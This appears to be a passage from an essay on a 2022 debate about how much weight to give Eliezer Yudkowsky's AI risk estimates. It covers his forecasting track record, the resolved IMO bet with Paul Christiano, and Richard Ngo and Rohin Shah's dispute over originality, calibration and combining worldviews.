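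Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had overrated this reasoning, and cited an objection by Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. Shah clarified in the thread that he objected only to the direct inference from coherence to catastrophe, which says that an intelligent AI will look like a utility maximiser and so will seek power. He had more sympathy for a second argument, that achieving things usually requires beliefs and goals, so AI systems that people build to achieve things may well have separate beliefs and goals, and their goals may be bad. Shah thought that Yudkowsky's 2016 introductory talk would lead most listeners to the first argument, as similar rhetoric had once led him, but that Yudkowsky might have been giving a short form of the second. Garfinkel said that on reflection he might remove the example altogether.

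The defenders are right about these two cases. Readers who think the arguments were weak can doubt Yudkowsky's estimate for that reason, without using his track record, and those who think the arguments were strong have no error to count. Christiano made a similar point when a commenter proposed adding Yudkowsky's near-certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to the list. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but said that nothing had happened since to test the claim, so it wasn't really part of a track record.

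Garfinkel relied on old material because recent forecasts about transformative technology have seldom had time to come true or fail. But this leaves readers with clear forecasts from a much younger Yudkowsky and more recent claims that are still in dispute.

### How much two misses prove

Habryka was confident that he could write an even more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism. If he was right, readers can learn little about Yudkowsky in particular from the fact that someone could compile a list like Garfinkel's. Garfinkel had called his examples cherry-picked, but readers still have to judge how much that matters.

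Suppose a forecaster has made 20 independent predictions, and that a good forecaster gets 10% wrong and a poor one 40%. Two predictions chosen at random are 16 times as likely to both be wrong if the forecaster is poor than if the forecaster is good. But if a critic searches the whole record and reports two wrong predictions, a reader learns only that there were at least two, which would usually be true of a good forecaster as well.

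| What the reader learns | Chance if the forecaster is good | Chance if the forecaster is poor | Odds in favour of "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two predictions drawn at random were both misses | 1% | 16% | 16 to 1 |
| A record of 20 contains at least two misses | 61% | over 99% | 1.6 to 1 |
| A record of 20 contains at least five misses | 4% | 95% | 22 to 1 |
| A record of 100 contains at least five misses | 98% | over 99% | about even |

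The third row shows why the disputed examples matter so much. If all five of Garfinkel's substantive examples were errors and Yudkowsky had made only about 20 comparable predictions, the examples would be strong evidence even though Garfinkel picked them. If Yudkowsky had made 100, they would show almost nothing. Nobody in the dispute counted Yudkowsky's predictions, and he has written a great deal.

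The two clear misses may be even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because they aren't independent. Yudkowsky made both within about two years, and both reflect a belief that technology was about to advance very quickly. One commenter noted that the only strong examples came from the same, very early stage of his career, although Garfinkel had described a pattern that recurred at every stage. The failed claim about computing power gives Garfinkel some support, since Yudkowsky was 29 when he debated Hanson.

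### Forecasts that have resolved since 2022

One later forecast avoids most of these problems, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both gave probabilities in advance. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, and Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the usual time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

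In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on the International Math Olympiad. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The deadline had caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had once referred to the end of 2025. On the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had asked that only an AI built before the contest count. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's original post said he had confirmed the result.

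Yudkowsky therefore won, but not by much. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky had given it twice Christiano's probability. Christiano had said in advance that this would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, meaning evidence that favours one forecaster over the other by two to one. He had also expected to raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he warned that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky.

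Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives another reason for caution. The AI systems won gold by solving problems of easy to medium difficulty, which earlier systems could sometimes solve. They failed the one hard problem, which was among the three hardest at any Olympiad since 2000. The result still counts in Yudkowsky's favour as a forecaster of AI progress, and against the idea that he always does worse than more cautious people, but it isn't evidence about whether advanced AI would kill anyone.

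A larger test began in the same month as Garfinkel's post. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who have proven forecasting records, and others were experts on particular risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The institute wanted to know, among other things, whether people who are accurate in the short run give different long-run estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so these scores give an outsider no reason to prefer either group's long-run estimates.

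The tournament's organisers set the questions before anyone knew the answers, so no critic could pick only the failures. A record like this for Yudkowsky would be much better evidence than Garfinkel's examples. But it would mostly measure how well he predicts things like benchmark scores over a few years, and readers would still have to decide how relevant that skill is to judging an event with no precedent.

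## Whether originality should count for more than calibration

Richard Ngo thought that people choosing whom to defer to should care much more about original thinking than about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Commenting on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he agreed that some people relied on Yudkowsky too much and that there was a good case for calling him overconfident. But he called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than any other smart person who has spent a reasonable time on AI risk. Ngo thought a mixed track record was unavoidable for people who break new ground. If nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, he said, that was almost always because the researcher had never made any big claims.

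Ngo believed that a small number of people produce most of the important new ideas. He thought most effective altruists underrate this because the arguments for AI risk look obvious in hindsight, and people don't realise how much worse they would have been at coming up with those arguments. He also considered the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post.

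Garfinkel accepted Ngo's case that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said it didn't show that Yudkowsky's credences deserved unusual weight. Someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be a poor judge of whether its probability is 5% or 99%. The shift in opinion didn't convince Garfinkel either. It is good evidence for Yudkowsky only if people changed their minds because they had weighed his arguments, and Garfinkel suspected that many had simply deferred to him.

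### What being first shows

Garfinkel later compared Yudkowsky with other pioneers. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did, and the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, if he were still alive, wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of that theory.

Garfinkel still thought people should usually defer somewhat more to pioneers, who have had longer to think. But pioneers may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early only because they were more confident than the evidence then justified. People who were persuaded later have also shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example was Holden Karnofsky, an influential effective altruist who had publicly dismissed AI risk, then took it seriously and wrote an analysis of his mistake.

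The worry about overconfidence fits Yudkowsky quite well. A person who expects catastrophe from every powerful new technology will be among the first to warn about a real one, and Yudkowsky warned about nanotechnology before he warned about AI. But a gloomy temperament alone wouldn't lead anyone to his argument that a system can score well in training without acquiring the intended goal. His originality is good evidence that he can find important considerations, but weaker evidence that he can judge their combined weight.

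Garfinkel also denied that Yudkowsky's influence was in itself a reason to defer to him, though he thought it had probably been very good for the world. He imagined a case in which Yudkowsky wrote the same things but published none of them, and a freak magnetic storm put the ideas into the heads of his would-be readers. Yudkowsky would have had no influence in that case, but Garfinkel thought he would deserve just as much deference.

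A commenter replied that people who do important work probably have accurate beliefs about what is important. If Yudkowsky had never published, he would get no credit for seeing that these ideas were worth publishing. That is fair, but it doesn't help much in estimating the size of the risk. Even a 5% chance of extinction would be enough reason to spend a career on AI safety, so Yudkowsky's choice of career can't show that the risk is nearer 99%. His early choices were also mixed, since he later decided that his institute's first plan for building AI had neglected safety.

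Commenters disagreed about how influential Yudkowsky had been. One said he deserved more credit than anyone else for the community's habit of making bets and forecasts. Another pointed out that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had published his book on forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005, both before Yudkowsky's best-known essays. The first commenter then gave Yudkowsky somewhat less credit.

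### Why counting misses favours cautious people

A critic who counts only mistakes will prefer people who say little, because they make few. Ngo thought this method also favours people who report their all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account, over those who report their inside view, which comes from their own model of the subject.

Suppose a researcher's own model gives a probability of 90%, colleagues say 10%, and the researcher publicly says 30%. The 30% may be the most accurate estimate available, but a listener who averages it with the colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues' views twice and never hears about the model. Ngo feared a cycle in which everyone defers to people who are themselves deferring, while critics use a few cherry-picked errors to discredit those who think for themselves in public.

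He added that it is hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's own models are badly calibrated or whether he reports his inside view while others report adjusted ones. For example, Rohin Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. One person guessed that his all-things-considered figure was less extreme, and another guessed about 95%. The second person said Yudkowsky used numbers like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", which meant assuming he was never too pessimistic, and thought this was a terrible practice. Such a number is hard to use because it leaves out the possibility that he is wrong.

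Part of Ngo's complaint disappears if people count successes as well. In a side discussion of many-worlds, a former physicist argued that someone who confidently asserts a truth deserves more credit than someone who accepts it cautiously. Standard scoring rules work this way, which is how Yudkowsky gained on Christiano over the Mathematical Olympiad. But another commenter noted that someone who is 99.9999999% sure a coin will land heads has reasoned badly even if it does. A fair scoring method therefore lets original thinkers benefit from being bold but can still penalise them for being too sure.

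### How much weight commenters would give him

One commenter thought that from about 2004 to 2014 Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AI risk, then decided that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had probably been slightly better. After 2014, the commenter would still have put Yudkowsky in the top ten. The commenter also thought that many people deferred to Yudkowsky too much, and that he was overconfident and poor at understanding other people's positions. The commenter advised people to move towards his estimates without adopting them, and to conclude "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance of doom is 99%.

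This is close to Bensinger's view that Yudkowsky should get a large share of a much smaller total. Both give him more weight than Garfinkel did, but neither would lead a newcomer to near-certainty.

Someone else thought the focus on Yudkowsky left out Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who reportedly had similar models and a similar estimate of the chance of doom. Someone replied that this wasn't much independent evidence, because a person who disagreed would have been unlikely to get the job. Soares's agreement is still some evidence, since he is capable and studied the arguments before accepting them. But because of that selection, his estimate and Yudkowsky's together are weaker evidence than two estimates reached independently.

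### When the exact probability matters

Ngo and Shah argued at length about whether it matters if Yudkowsky's probabilities are too high. Shah thought Ngo was generalising from research, where people mainly need to know which ideas to take seriously. People need probabilities when they have to make a decision now. A funder, for example, might have to decide whether to move nearly all the money for biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases) to AI.

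Ngo replied that few decisions are both that simple and sensitive to the credences in dispute. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% confident of his main claims and should be 45% confident. That is a serious forecasting error, but it changes a grant's estimated value only by a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a field like AI alignment. Someone objected that a factor of two can be decisive when an action might do great harm as well as great good, as in nuclear policy, where every strategy might lead to war.

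Shah thought the differences were far larger than a factor of two. Work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction achieves its purpose only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, such work matters in only one case in 10,000, so its value falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah estimated, its value falls by a factor of less than two. He also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher, while Shah himself would give them more than 50%.

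Ngo objected that Shah was taking Yudkowsky's opinions one at a time. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money could do little to make AI safer, so a funder who accepted his whole outlook might not move the biosecurity money. Ngo wanted people to defer to worldviews after correcting them for overconfidence. A worldview here is a connected set of beliefs that yields answers and recommended actions on many questions.

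His example was a hypothetical organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, so that he could do more research. Its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind that research are true. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this 90% likely and everyone else in the field thinks it 10% likely. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight uses about 0.1. Someone who halves his confidence and then gives him 30% of the weight gets

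0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference. Without halving Yudkowsky's confidence, the result would be 0.34.

Shah called this a crazy way to compare projects. If supporters of deworming are 70% sure that it beats giving poor people cash, and critics are 50% sure, the two sides' estimates of its value could still differ by more than a factor of 1.4. The probability that a project's supporters are right doesn't measure how much better the project is than the alternative.

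But Shah and Ngo also measured different changes. Shah compared accepting Yudkowsky's figures completely with accepting his own, while Ngo compared giving Yudkowsky some weight with giving him almost none. The table applies a simple weighted average to the biosecurity example, using 99.99% for Yudkowsky and 50% for everyone else.

| Weight on Yudkowsky's estimate | Combined chance of doom from AI | Factor by which biosecurity loses value |
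|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2 |
| 30% | 65% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 95% | 20 |
| 100% | 99.99% | 10,000 |

Yudkowsky's extreme figure has little effect at moderate weights, and only people who defer to him almost completely get anything like Shah's factor of 10,000. The method of averaging also matters, since a weighted average of log-odds gives a factor of about 17 even at a 30% weight. Shah thought Garfinkel was probably writing for people who gave Yudkowsky's actual worldview a lot of weight. Ngo's calculation doesn't describe these readers, for whom the exact number matters a great deal.

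### Dividing resources among worldviews

Ngo then explained that, instead of averaging estimates, people should work out what each worldview recommends and find a compromise between the plans. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview a credence of perhaps 15 or 20%. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has a related problem, since several worldviews it finds plausible favour different causes.

Shah restated the proposal as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources among their recommended policies in proportion to those weights. He thought this was reasonable and accepted that most of his earlier calculations no longer applied. But the weights still mattered, because cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of the resources to other people's plans, and a post like Garfinkel's could lead readers to make such a cut.

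Ngo thought the practical effect would be smaller, because supporters of each worldview could trade influence over decisions that mattered little to them for influence over those that mattered most. Shah answered that they would all want money and people's time, and that what one group got, another would lose. Ngo said that in 2022 the alignment field didn't know how to use more funding. Shah pointed to other resources, such as newcomers. He said that raising Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20% would mean introducing twice as many of them to the field through Yudkowsky's ideas. Shah's argument is stronger, because a doubled share still matters even if bargaining can prevent waste.

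Shah and Ngo also disagreed about how to set the weights. Both thought the ideal measure was how much good a person's advice would do, which nobody can observe in advance. Shah gave each of three substitutes for it a score out of ten, and Ngo gave his own scores for two of them.

| Evidence about a person | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link to future impact (Shah) | Link to future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
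| Beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Coherence of their worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely results of their past advice | 1 | 7 | no score |

Shah rated coherence low because most experts are coherent about their own subject and many popular science books are coherent but wrong. Ngo replied that experts become much less coherent on unfamiliar questions, as when machine-learning researchers discuss AGI. He scored having beliefs that point in the right direction at 3, slightly higher than having exact credences.

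Ngo also found past advice easier to judge than Shah did. The main result of Yudkowsky's advice was that people started technical work on alignment much earlier, which both men considered good. Shah agreed that the overall effect was probably positive but had doubts. Several machine-learning researchers had dismissed the subject as "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". Others, such as Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, might have drawn attention to the risk without Yudkowsky. His forceful rhetoric might also have led people to work on the wrong problems.

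The scores were quick guesses, but they show that Shah and Ngo disagreed little about Garfinkel's method. Shah claimed only that past beliefs were relevant and fairly easy to check, not that they were enough to decide whom to trust. Ngo accepted that people could use past beliefs, as long as they remembered that their real goal was to get good advice.

### Ngo's later theory

A few weeks after Garfinkel's post, Ngo (2022) set out his full position in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He contrasted an "epistemic approach", in which people combine credences and then decide what to do, with a "policy approach", in which they work out what each worldview recommends and then combine the recommendations. He cited one of Garfinkel's comments as an example of the epistemic approach.

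Ngo illustrated the difference with the example of applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One adviser thinks you will probably get in and probably regret going. Another thinks you will probably be rejected but would be happy there. To use invented numbers, if the first adviser gives a 90% chance of admission and a 10% chance of being happy if admitted, and the second gives 10% and 90%, each thinks there is a 9% chance that you will get in and be happy. If you average their answers to each question separately, you get 50% and 50%, and so a 25% chance of a good outcome. Both advisers would tell you not to put much effort into applying, but the averages make it look more worthwhile than either believes.

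Ngo imagined combining policies through a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to that worldview's weight. Delegates use their votes on the decisions that matter most to them. He admitted that compromises can be hard to find and that people have little evidence about how well past advice worked. A full theory of bargaining between worldviews, he added, might be more complicated than the problem it was meant to solve. But he thought that people understand compromise intuitively and that real decisions usually offer more than two options.

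In the theory, calibration matters little because an overconfident person may still rank the options correctly. Ngo told Shah that someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 90% would probably both recommend working on it. That is plausible for those numbers, but 5% and 99% can lead to opposite advice. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI with almost a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but someone who puts the total risk from AI at 5% has good reason to reject it.

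A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* thought the policy approach was "totally the wrong direction", because it treats each worldview as a black box. The commenter said most worldviews make strong predictions about only a few things, so people can often combine the useful parts. Yudkowsky might say that alignment would be easy only if two conditions both held, and that they can't. Shah might say that some method solves most problems, so it will solve alignment too. Both rules may work well elsewhere, and people can look for the reason one of them fails for alignment. Until they find it, they should admit they don't know which one is wrong.

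Ngo agreed that opening the box is better when people can do it, but his theory was for people who have to act before they have resolved such a contradiction. The commenter ended by suspecting that the two of them largely agreed. Garfinkel's newcomers have to act before they can tell whether Yudkowsky's rule or Shah's fails for alignment, so they have to decide how much weight to give each man.
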